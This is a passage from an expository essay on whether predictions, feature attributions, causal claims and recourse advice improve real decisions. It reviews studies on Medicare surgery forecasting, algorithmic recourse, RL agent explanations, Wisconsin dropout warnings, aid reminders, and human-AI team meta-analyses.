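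The rule compares acting with doing nothing. If the doctor has a second treatment that would gain 20, the one that gains 15 is the wrong choice. Side effects also count against a treatment, and predicting each one requires a further causal claim. A correct explanation of what caused an illness includes none of this information.

### When a forecast is enough

One objection is that people act sensibly on forecasts every day without any causal belief about the features behind them. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two people. One is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, so she only needs to know how likely rain is.

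The paper expresses the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's value at a given level of the outcome. Estimating it requires a forecast, because an umbrella, for example, is worth more in heavy rain. The second term is the value the action has because it changes the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so its second term is zero. A rain dance could only help by bringing rain, so its first term is zero.

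If getting wet has a disutility of 10 and carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 2, the expected gain from carrying one is 10p − 2, where p is the probability of rain. Carrying it is worthwhile whenever p is above 20%. A barometer reading is a good feature for estimating p, even though moving the needle would not prevent rain.

She doesn't need a causal belief about the features, but she still relies on two causal beliefs about the action: that umbrellas keep people dry and that they don't cause rain. Both are so obvious that they are left implicit in the payoff function, which Kleinberg and colleagues assume the policymaker knows.

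A forecast is therefore enough when the gain from acting depends on the case only through the forecast, and the decision maker already knows how to calculate the gain from it. This is true of the umbrella, where the gain is 10p − 2, and of a treatment known to halve everyone's risk, where the gain is 50p − 5. It isn't true of the two patients in the table, because the gain depends on how each responds to treatment. The forecast must also be accurate for the cases at hand.

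The paper's real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Patients need months to recover from the operation, so it does little for someone who will die within the year. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a lasso model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients, using 3,305 features, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. For the riskiest 1%, the paper reports a death rate of 56% in its text and 43.5% in its table. The researchers estimate that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million.

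This comes close to an umbrella problem, but only because of choices the researchers made on causal grounds. They left out deaths in the first month, since the surgery may have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might benefit more from a new joint, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary much with predicted risk. They concede that some of the operations may have followed fractures. Refusing surgery to someone with a broken hip could well shorten her life, and the refusal would then change an outcome that the researchers assumed it would not affect.

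The forecast also can't show whether the exchange is fair. With a death rate of 24%, about three in four of the patients who lost their place would have lived through the year. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that there would be 38,533 such postponed operations.

In the pneumonia project, sending patients home would have taken away care that affected their survival, so the second term of the formula was not zero. An accurate forecast of deaths in hospital couldn't provide that term, even though the project looked like another umbrella problem.

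### Choosing among several actions

A decision maker with a perfect forecast and complete causal knowledge may still have no good way to choose an action. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) discusses a college that wants fewer students to drop out. Tutoring helps students who never learned the calculus their courses require, and financial aid helps those who work so many hours in paid jobs that they have no time to study. Midterm grades predict well who will leave, but both problems lower grades, so the college can't tell from a low grade which kind of help to offer. An attribution showing that the forecast relied on low grades wouldn't help the college choose either.

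The paper measures how useful a piece of information is for acting by its action value. This is the expected gain from choosing the best action for each result, minus the cost of those actions:

V(M) = E[u(Y after the best action given M)] − E[u(Y)] − E[cost of that action]

Here M is the measurement and u(Y) is the value of the outcome. The following numbers fit the paper's simplest case. Of 1,600 students, 300 lack only calculus, 300 lack only time, 100 lack both and 900 lack neither. Without help, only the 900 will stay. Keeping a student is worth 100, either kind of help costs 30, and the college can give each student only one kind. The table shows what the college gains from its best plan if it can learn only one fact about each student.

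| What the college learns | Accuracy as a forecast | Students tutored | Students kept by tutoring | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will leave | 100% | 700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Whether the student lacks calculus | 81% | 400 | 300 | 18,000 |
| Whether the student lacks only calculus | 75% | 300 | 300 | 21,000 |

The college gains less as the forecast becomes more accurate. With the perfect forecast, it tutors all 700 students who would otherwise leave, and 400 of them don't benefit. Offering all 700 financial aid would have the same result. The least accurate of the three forecasts identifies exactly the students who will stay if tutored.

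Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for outcomes and causes that are each either good or bad. If one action would secure the good outcome whatever a person's situation, no measurement has a higher action value than the outcome itself. If no such action exists, some other measurement has a higher action value than even a perfect forecast, as long as acting costs less than the outcome is worth. The forecast can still help when combined with another measurement. In the example, a calculus test and the forecast together yield 39,000, because the college can offer financial aid to the students who will leave but know their calculus. A calculus test and a survey about jobs together yield 42,000.

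The theorem assumes that the college knows exactly how each problem leads to dropping out and can pay for a fixed number of equally priced measurements. Real colleges already have grades, whereas a calculus test takes time and staff. In the example, replacing the forecast with the test gains 9,000 over 1,600 students, so the test is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 5.6 per student. In medicine, a few signs are cheap to check and indicate a specific treatment. Liu and colleagues mention the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, in contrast to a cough, which could come from Covid or a cold.

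### From counterfactual explanations to recourse

The college acts on behalf of its students. An applicant whom a lender's model has turned down must act for herself, and the actions by which she can reverse the decision are called recourse. Research on recourse grew out of counterfactual explanations, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017. For an applicant with features x_F and a model h, such an explanation is the solution to

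minimise dist(x, x_F) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x_F)

A counterfactual explanation describes the most similar applicant who would get the other decision. Berk Ustun and colleagues then replaced similarity with a measure of how hard the changes are to make, and excluded impossible ones, such as getting younger. But they still assumed that an applicant can change the listed features without changing any others.

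Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that features affect one another. Suppose a lender calculates a score as 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings and accepts scores of 47 or more. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 30 scores 40, which is 7 points short. Each extra unit of income also adds 0.4 to her savings.

An extra unit of income raises her score by 0.5 directly and by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through her savings, so she needs 7 / 0.7 = 10 more units of income. If the inputs were independent, she would need 7 / 0.5 = 14.

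| | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 14 more income, as the independent calculation expects | 64 | 30 | 47 |
| 14 more income, as it turns out | 64 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| 10 more income | 60 | 34 | 47 |

Karimi and colleagues do this calculation in three steps, which they take from Pearl. First, they work out how much of the applicant's savings her income doesn't explain. Her income accounts for 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the other 10 must come from something else, such as an inheritance. Second, they set her income to its new value, 60. Third, they recompute everything that depends on income while keeping the 10 fixed, which gives savings of 0.4 × 60 + 10 = 34.

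In this example, the independent calculation only overstates the extra income she needs, but in other cases following it can fail completely. If better-paid work meant moving to an expensive city, so that each extra unit of income lowered savings by 0.4, then 14 more units would raise her score by only 4.2 and the lender would refuse her again. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example in which a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual explanation recommends a higher altitude. The air is colder there, so the predicted yield may not improve. They prove that changing only the listed features is guaranteed to produce the result the explanation describes only if those features have no effect on any others.

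They also tried their method on a German dataset of loan applicants. The model classed one 32-year-old man, who had asked for $1,938, as a risky customer. The older method's advice was to wait until he was 38. Theirs was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which by their calculation takes 42% less effort. Over 50 rejected applicants, the older advice required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These percentages depend on how the researchers defined effort. They divided each change by the range of the feature and added up the results, which sets how many dollars of credit count as equal to a year of waiting. If the man needs the whole $1,938 to repair his van, a loan of $1,138 may be useless to him. Applying the decision rule requires knowing the burden each change would place on him, which the dataset doesn't record.

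The advice also depends on the accuracy of the causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a later proof by Karimi and others that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. With only a diagram of which features affect which, Karimi and others could still offer actions that work with high probability. In the loan example, the advice fails if 0.4 is an average and this applicant saves only 0.2 of each extra unit of income, because 10 more units then raise her score by 6, which leaves her one point short.

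### Changing the score or changing the outcome

The causal methods of Karimi and colleagues still aim to change the model's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes changing the decision (acceptance) from changing the outcome the model is supposed to predict (improvement). In its example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor can get in by taking cough drops, but she will be just as infectious as before, because symptoms are an effect of infection. Getting vaccinated lowers both her predicted risk and her actual risk.

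Their method looks for the cheapest action a that makes the good outcome likely enough:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after a | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here Y is the real outcome instead of the model's output, and γ is the required probability. The method never recommends changing an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom, because that can't improve the outcome.

König and colleagues compared the new method with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse in four simulations with known true effects. In three of them, applicants could raise their score by changing an effect of the outcome. Following either older method got people accepted but improved the real outcome for almost nobody. In one of these simulations, about hiring programmers, the older methods recommended only that applicants improve their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, for example by adding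 more entries. The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience. In the fourth simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, and causal recourse improved the outcome for about half of the people.

Improvement can also guarantee a minimum rate of acceptance. If the lender's predictions remain accurate after people have acted, and the lender accepts everyone with a predicted probability above t, at least a share (γ − t) / (1 − t) of those who acted will be accepted. For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is 90%.

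An action policy has to specify whose outcome it is meant to serve. An applicant wants the interview, and a few hours on GitHub are far less of a burden than a degree. The decision rule may favour the cosmetic change when it is applied to her values and burdens, even if it favours the degree when applied to the employer's. König and colleagues allow that gaming a model can be justified if the model does something morally questionable. They add that someone rejected by a model because of her country of origin may prefer to contest the decision, which requires an explanation of the model rather than advice.

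For applicants, one argument for improving their actual skills is that the benefit of cosmetic changes doesn't last. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many applicants follow the same advice and the company then retrains its model. If thousands of people inflate their GitHub profiles, the profiles stop predicting skill, and the new model gives them less weight. In simulations based on college admissions data, one third of the new training data came from people who had followed the advice. Their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but didn't change when the advice focused on improvement.

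The comparison favours their method because the researchers deliberately made the cosmetic changes easier, so the older methods were bound to recommend them. Each simulation also had only one cause and one effect of the outcome. The paper also reports a result that goes against its own recommendation. In an invented example, every graduate has GitHub activity, 55% of graduates are qualified, and the company rejects only people who have neither a degree nor activity. Those people tend to work less independently, so getting a degree makes just 18% of them qualified. It also makes them look exactly like the other graduates. Once they account for a fifth of the training data, only 43% of people with a degree and activity are qualified, and the retrained model rejects all of them. The advice to get a degree stopped working, even though a degree is a real cause of skill, because the company had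 used an effect of skill to decide who needed advice.

### Explaining what a trained agent does

An explanation of a video-game agent's learned policy, the rule it uses to pick moves, can look like advice on how to play.

Saliency maps, an early way to explain such agents, highlight the parts of the screen that matter most to the agent's choice. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used these maps on agents trained to play Atari games. They wanted to learn what strong agents attend to, how this changes during training, and whether an agent chooses its moves for the right reasons. They report that the maps helped non-experts reason about the agents.

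A highlighted area on a saliency map is weak evidence for the explanations people draw from it. Suppose an agent has to knock bricks out of a wall with a ball, and the map highlights the area around a gap in the wall. A viewer may conclude that the agent is aiming for the gap. She can test this by intervening on the game, moving only the gap and checking whether the agent's play moves with it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen introduced tests of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. After testing three types of map on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for finding hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

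Causal graphs contain more specific claims. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses them to explain agents that play MicroRTS, a simple war game in which two players gather resources, build barracks and produce several types of fighting unit. Experts first choose features that people can understand, in this case the number of units of each type on each side. For every pair of features, a program then estimates how one affects the next change in the other, holding the rest fixed. It draws an arrow if the 95% interval for this effect excludes zero. One graph covers all the recorded games, and smaller graphs with a strength on each arrow describe single moments.

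In one such moment, the graph had an arrow from blue barracks to blue "ranged" units, which shoot from a distance, and a negative arrow from blue ranged units to red "heavy" units. The researchers read this as a strategy for the blue agent. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks did destroy a red heavy unit. They also intervened by producing an extra blue heavy unit, which also destroyed a red heavy unit. Two successes in a single game are encouraging but don't establish how large the effects are.

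Zhang and colleagues call the graphs surrogates for the policy's behaviour in the recorded games and don't claim to have recovered the agent's reasoning. Even as descriptions of the game, the arrows depend on strong assumptions. The method requires that the features include everything that affects both ends of an arrow, but counts of units leave out where the units are. If red's army is close to the blue base, blue may both build more units and lose more of them. The graph also changes with the threshold. An arrow from red barracks to red heavy units appears at 90% but disappears at 95%, even though barracks produce heavy units in the game. At 99%, the graph also loses the arrows between blue heavy and blue ranged units, which the researchers had interpreted as a trade-off in the agent's production.

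Eight people with long experience of strategy games tried the system and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Graph of all games | Graph of one moment |
|---|---|---|
| It helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with the explanations | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| It included enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| I am confident the agents will act as explained | not asked | 4.38 |
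| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | not asked | 4.00 |
| The explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies | not asked | 4.75 |

The participants also answered questions about what would happen next in a game. They got 8 out of 8 right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it, but Zhang and colleagues say that the study was too small for statistical conclusions. It's unclear what the graph was compared with. According to the main text, people without it could look at Shapley values, but the appendix mentions only the current and earlier states of the game. One of the published questions asks which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more heavy units, and participants could more or less read the answer off the graph's arrows. The highest rating, 4.75, was for consistency with the agents' strategies, which participants could judge only from the games they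 watched.

Even a completely accurate graph would give a human player no reason to copy the agent, because it doesn't compare the agent's strategy with an alternative. A clear, consistent strategy can still lose. It may also work only against certain opponents, and in these games the opponent was always the same program, the winner of a 2020 competition. Agents can also have different goals from the people who watch them. If a driving agent earns reward only for speed, a faithful explanation of its driving doesn't give someone who also cares about safety a reason to drive the same way.

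A strategy that works for the agent may also fail for a human player. Suppose the agent wins 70% of its games by attacking early with all its workers. It can give every worker a new order at each step, which a person can't do. A human player who copies the attack might win 30% of her games, compared with 45% when she builds up slowly. Her decision rule should then count the effect of attacking early as a loss of 15 percentage points, and she would have to play both ways to measure it.

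## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

People perform better on average with help from AI than without it, but there is little evidence on how much of the gain comes from explanations. Two large field studies in education measured the effects of acting on predictions, but neither varied the explanation. Several experiments did vary it, but their participants compared models or answered questions about invented people, so their answers didn't affect anyone's health or schooling.

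### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

An early warning system predicts which students won't finish high school, so that staff can help them. Wisconsin ran one from 2012 to 2023. At the start of each school year, the system used more than 40 features to estimate every middle-school student's chance of graduating on time, and labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. High-school counsellors used the labels to decide which new students to look at first.

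Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared predictions for about 215,000 students with their outcomes. Almost 97% of the students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. When one student graduated and another didn't, the system had given the graduate the better score about 80% of the time. But its predicted chances of graduation were too low, especially for White students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the system predicted about 35% for White students and about 60% for other students. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White students before other students with the same real risk.

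Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just above and just below the cut-offs between them. The system labelled a student high-risk if her predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. Students on either side of this cut-off and close to it were alike on average except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would be an effect of the label. Among 1,888 students close to the high-risk cut-off, the label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

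An effect of 5 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, and the estimate covers only students near the cutoff, who had the lowest predicted risk of all those labelled high-risk. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of a similar system in 73 schools. After a year, it found slightly less chronic absence but no change in suspensions or low grades.

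It is unclear what help the label led to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what the schools did. The comparison also can't show whether explanations would have helped, because students on the two sides of the line had similar features on average, so explanations of their scores would have been similar too.

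A second analysis suggests that explaining each student's score would add little to the choice of whom to help. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes and local incomes. They then compared the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk under each model. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group. They argue that a programme that raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would do equally well with either group. This is true if the programme helps both groups equally, which they assume and couldn't test. An explanation might still help a counsellor choose between, say, tutoring and a talk with the parents, but testing that would require records of the help each student got.

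### Reminders about student aid

The assumption that everyone benefits equally from an intervention did not hold in two randomised trials in New York. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses these trials, which involved more than 53,000 community-college students who had to renew their applications for federal financial aid. Randomly chosen students got extra texts and emails about renewing. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

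Athey and colleagues then asked which half of the students a college should remind if it couldn't remind everyone. They could test any rule for choosing that half without a new trial, by comparing the students it picked who had received reminders with those it picked who hadn't. They fitted each rule on nine tenths of the 2017 data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times.

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
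|---|---|
| Random half | 50% |
| Least likely to renew without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Largest estimated effect, from a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest estimated effect, from a simple formula | About 75% |

A causal forest repeatedly splits the students into groups that respond as differently as possible to reminders, and averages the results of thousands of such splits. The simple formula starts from an ordinary prediction of who will renew and assumes that a reminder adds the same amount β to everyone's log-odds:

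logit P(renew) = α(x) + βt

Here α(x) depends on the student's features, and t is 1 if she gets reminders and 0 otherwise. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%. If β is 0.25, for example, reminders raise a 5% chance by 1.3 percentage points, a 50% chance by 6.2 and a 90% chance by 2.0. Most of the students who seemed to need reminders the most were too unlikely to renew for a text message to change the outcome.

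Sending reminders to the students at highest risk was therefore worse than choosing students at random, however accurate the predictions of risk were. Athey and colleagues cite a similar problem in business. In a 2018 study, Ascarza found that a company's retention programme did considerably worse when it targeted the customers most likely to leave than when it targeted those it was estimated to affect most.

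No adviser or student in these trials saw an explanation, and the researchers calculated the rules after the reminders had gone out. The gains therefore show the value of estimating the right quantity. The trials also illustrate which facts would be worth explaining. Students who had dropped out before the reminders went out responded less than those still enrolled, so a college could reasonably remind enrolled students first. It wouldn't need to know why they respond more, because the trial measured the difference. The causal forest's list of important features, which includes age and grades, is much less useful because, as Athey and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether older students respond more or less than younger ones, or by how much.

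### Experiments that varied the explanation

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether feature attributions help people choose the better of two models. Each of 796 online workers saw ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and had to pick the one that would be more accurate in real use. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both in New York, so the New York model was always the right choice. Some participants saw Shapley values (SHAP), and others saw the coefficients of a lasso or of ridge regression, a similar method that shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. A control group saw random numbers presented as feature importances.

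| Explanation | Correct, 19 numeric features | Correct, with eight more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Shapley values | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random numbers, which contained no information, were still right 60% of the time with the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose whichever model had the smaller displayed error, despite instructions not to rely on it. This would have given 50% correct answers with the smaller set and 60% with the larger one, almost exactly the observed rates. With the larger set, people who saw Shapley values were right 69.5% of the time, about 9 points more than the random-number group. Without that group for comparison, the result would look like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing. With the smaller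 set, the gain over random numbers was only 3 points, which could be chance.

With the larger set of features, people did 13.5 points worse when they saw ridge coefficients than when they saw random numbers, so a faithful explanation can be worse than a meaningless one. The reason is unclear because people who saw ridge coefficients were judging ridge models, while those who saw Shapley values were judging different models. The experiment also had no group that saw no explanation. Choosing a model is a decision about software, and people can make it without a true belief about what makes apartments expensive.

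*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) compared Shapley values with a causal graph. Its 18 participants, none with expertise in machine learning, used both displays to reach a target, such as lowering the predicted price of a house from $35,000 to $25,000 with the fewest and smallest changes possible. The same causal model made the predictions for both displays. In the graph, setting a feature by hand blurred the arrows leading into it, so a participant who fixed the property tax, for example, could see that changing its causes would no longer affect it.

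Participants changed features that couldn't affect the prediction an average of 5.68 times with Shapley values and 3.00 times with the graph, a reduction of 47%. Total changes fell from 12.74 to 10.21, but neither this difference nor the difference in time was statistically significant. Hoque and Mueller conclude that better understanding didn't improve overall performance, because people with the graph made more changes to the features that mattered, but subtracting the useless changes leaves 7.06 with Shapley values and 7.21 with the graph, almost the same. The graph seems to have saved people about two and a half useless changes each, and the study was probably too small to detect this in a total that varied so much between people.

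Even a clear reduction in effort would have shown only that people could operate the model more efficiently. Participants saw the new prediction whenever they changed a feature, so they could reach the target by trial and error. The graph was also bound to be correct, because it displayed the same model that made the predictions. Nobody checked whether the same changes would lower the price of a real house.

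In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) studied everyday choices that involved no prediction model. In their first experiment, 1,718 online workers advised Jane, a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. They could recommend a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, seeing less of her friends or watching less TV. Of those who got no further information, 88.8% chose the diet, which the researchers counted as the correct answer. The share was 82.7% among people who first read a short text on the causes of weight gain, and 80.1% among those who saw the same causes in a diagram.

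The text and diagram reflected standard health guidance, so true causal information led people to worse choices by the researchers' standard. They counted a choice as correct if the action was the most direct cause of weight change, which is slightly different from having the largest effect. The diagram's plus and minus signs showed whether a cause raised or lowered weight but not by how much, so readers couldn't learn from them that a weekly walk does much less than a change of diet. Someone who learned from the diagram that exercise also matters may have chosen the walk for that reason. Accuracy also started at nearly 89%, so the information could lower it by more than it could raise it.

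Zheng and colleagues' second experiment, on managing type 2 diabetes, is better evidence because participants' familiarity with the subject varied. Causal information helped people without personal experience of diabetes but made those with experience do worse. In the third experiment, causal information raised the confidence of inexperienced people and lowered that of experienced people. The fourth suggested that these effects may depend more on whether people feel familiar with a subject than on what they actually know about it, and that people can in principle use causal models well enough.

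### People and AI together

Experiments like these use different tasks, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, gives a better view of the average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, most of them with AI that classifies or predicts. The most recent figures, from October 2026, cover generative AI and come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted the results.

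| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The unit is Hedges' g, a difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, +0.53 means people with AI score about 5 points higher than people without it. The second row means that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, working together improved results when people were better than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better.

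*AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the broadest evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they caused the larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. For example, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so explanations would look helpful even without having any effect if researchers tested them less often on crowdworkers. The paper doesn't highlight a similar advantage for explanations when it compares people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

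The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about attribution charts for risk scores. Its agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the result for crowdworkers is a reason not to generalise too quickly from Dinu and colleagues or Zheng and colleagues, who recruited all their participants on a crowdworking site.

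### When a true causal belief doesn't help

A true belief may not improve a choice if the reader already has a better belief. Someone who has managed her diabetes for years knows which meals raise her own blood sugar. An accurate diagram of the general causes may contain less than she knows, and if it makes her doubt her routine, she may switch to a worse one. Zheng and colleagues' finding that experienced people lost confidence is consistent with this account, but also with simple confusion. Conversely, people can keep a mistaken belief despite good information. *Causal information changes how we reason* cites evidence that beliefs affect which options seem reasonable even when the beliefs are wrong.

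In other cases, the decision maker has no suitable action. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin already knows well enough where its at-risk students are. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. They think the state lacks help that reliably improves students' prospects. If a school can offer only tutoring, an explanation that points to a different need gives the counsellor nothing new to do, though it could help whoever decides what the school offers.

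The reader may also defer to the system. Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 of them right. Without explanations, a doctor follows 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 70 correct decisions. If explanations persuade her to follow every recommendation, she makes 80. In an experiment, this would look like a benefit of explanations, although she no longer catches any of the errors. If the hospital then uses the system on patients for whom it is right only 60% of the time, she makes 60 correct decisions per 100 by following every recommendation, but would have made 65 by following correct and wrong ones at her old rates.

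A true causal claim can make a wrong prediction more believable. For example, it may be true that absences lead students to fail courses and leave school. A counsellor who reads this next to a high-risk label could easily accept the label for a student whose absences came from one bout of flu.

### A comparison that would separate the levels

An experiment could measure what each kind of claim adds by randomly assigning counsellors to groups that see different amounts of information about the same students. In this invented example, each group sees the information in its own row and every row above it.

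| Group | What the counsellor sees about one student |
|---|---|
| Prediction | She is at high risk of dropping out |
| Cluster | She belongs to a group of students with many absences and low maths marks |
| Causal claim | She misses maths because her bus arrives late, and this is why she is failing |
| Recommended action | Move her maths class to the afternoon |

If 70% of students graduate in the first group, 71% in the second, 75% in the third and 76% in the fourth, most of the improvement comes from the causal claims. A fifth group could see the prediction and the recommendation without the cluster or the causal claim. If its students did as well as those in the fourth group, the counsellors could choose well without knowing the reason, at least while the recommendations were good.

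Some cases should contain a wrong prediction, a false cause or a bad recommendation, because otherwise the group given recommendations could do best simply by following them. To make both comparisons in the meta-analyses, the researchers would also need a group of counsellors without the system and the results of following every recommendation automatically. They should ask the counsellors beforehand what they believe about dropping out, since Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on those beliefs. Including a meaningless display of the same length, like Dinu and colleagues' random numbers, would test whether people respond to the content or just to having more to read.

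To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 70% to 75%, the experiment would need about 1,250 students per group, even if each student's result were independent of the others. In practice, a counsellor who has learned why one student misses lessons will remember it when she meets the next, so researchers should assign whole schools to each group, which takes many more students.

None of the studies above ran this comparison. Hoque and Mueller compared attributions with causal claims but had no group that saw only the prediction. Two of Zheng and colleagues' three groups got the same causal claims in different formats, and no group saw a prediction, a cluster or a recommendation. Wan and colleagues' job-centre experiment compared a prediction alone with a prediction plus attributions in real work, but it measured the counsellors' confidence, not what happened to the job seekers.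 *AutoAnalysis* reports whether the AI gave an explanation, but not what kinds of claim it made.

Researchers may be able to run a cheaper version with existing data. Because the student-aid trials assigned reminders at random, Athey and colleagues' method can estimate the gain from any way of choosing students, including choices made by people. College advisers could see old student records with one of the four kinds of information and choose which students they would have reminded. They would have to make many thousands of choices, since the effect of a reminder can be measured only in averages, but no student would have to wait for the result.

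## How do working analysts check and challenge each level?

Unlike most participants in the experiments above, a working analyst can usually question an explanation before acting on it. Baber and colleagues distinguish four kinds of exchange between explainer and explainee: the two can align on or challenge the features they attend to (the situation model), and they can align on or challenge the reasons for picking those features (relevance).

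| | Align | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Situation model | The explainer points to particular features | The explainee disputes these features and asks which situation model the explainer is using |
| Relevance | The explainer gives the reason for choosing them | The explainee offers a different reason, or asks what would follow if a feature were present or absent |

Baber and colleagues argue that most explainable AI supports only the first column. They cite Langley's definition, in which an agent explains why it ranked one solution above others. A user can accept this account, but the definition gives her no way to dispute it. Some robots answer "why" questions about their plans, but researchers have paid less attention to how a user might challenge the answers.

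Alignment alone is no evidence that an explanation is true. Two analysts can attend to the same features, agree on why they matter and both be wrong. To find out whether they are wrong, one of them has to look for evidence against the explanation, and the kind of evidence depends on the level.

### What would overturn the smuggling explanation?

In Baber and colleagues' training exercise, the descriptions of the boxes on the yacht and in the van conflicted. To link the reports, two analysts must agree on some geography assumed in the evidence: the Angel Warehouse is in Leeds, Leeds is "up North", a road connects it with Exmouth, and the sea separates Exmouth from Roscoff in Brittany. Someone who thought the warehouse was in Exmouth would see no reason for the van to drive north, and would dispute the situation model before anyone mentioned drugs.

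Baber and colleagues don't list what would refute the explanation, but the exercise suggests a test for each claim.

| Level | Claim | Evidence that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The yacht and the van carried the same boxes | Dates showing that the van left before the yacht arrived |
| Cluster | Boxes on this route typically have conflicting descriptions | More records from the route, in which descriptions nearly always agree |
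| Causal belief | The descriptions conflict because someone is hiding white powder | Forensic tests that find only machine parts and electricals in the boxes |
| Action policy | Order forensic reports on the recovered boxes | A police decision to search the warehouse whatever the reports say |

The last row concerns only the value of the reports. If the police would do the same thing after any result, the tests aren't worth their cost, even if the analyst is right about the powder.

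Forensic tests can't settle the whole causal belief either. If they detect powder in a box labelled "machine parts", the person who wrote the label may have meant to deceive, or may have believed it. If they detect none, the powder could still be in boxes that nobody has recovered. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes puzzles, which new information can solve, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and may have no answer an analyst can know. Testing a recovered box can solve the puzzle of what it contains, but the intention behind its label is closer to a mystery.

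The suspicion of deceit is also hard to refute because every label fits it. "White powder" reveals the contents, and "machine parts" is a cover story. CREST warns developers that people can rationalise almost any combination of features after the fact, especially if it suits a story they already preferred. An analyst can guard against this by asking how likely the evidence would be if her belief were false. Bayes' rule puts this as a ratio:

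odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | belief true) / P(evidence | belief false)

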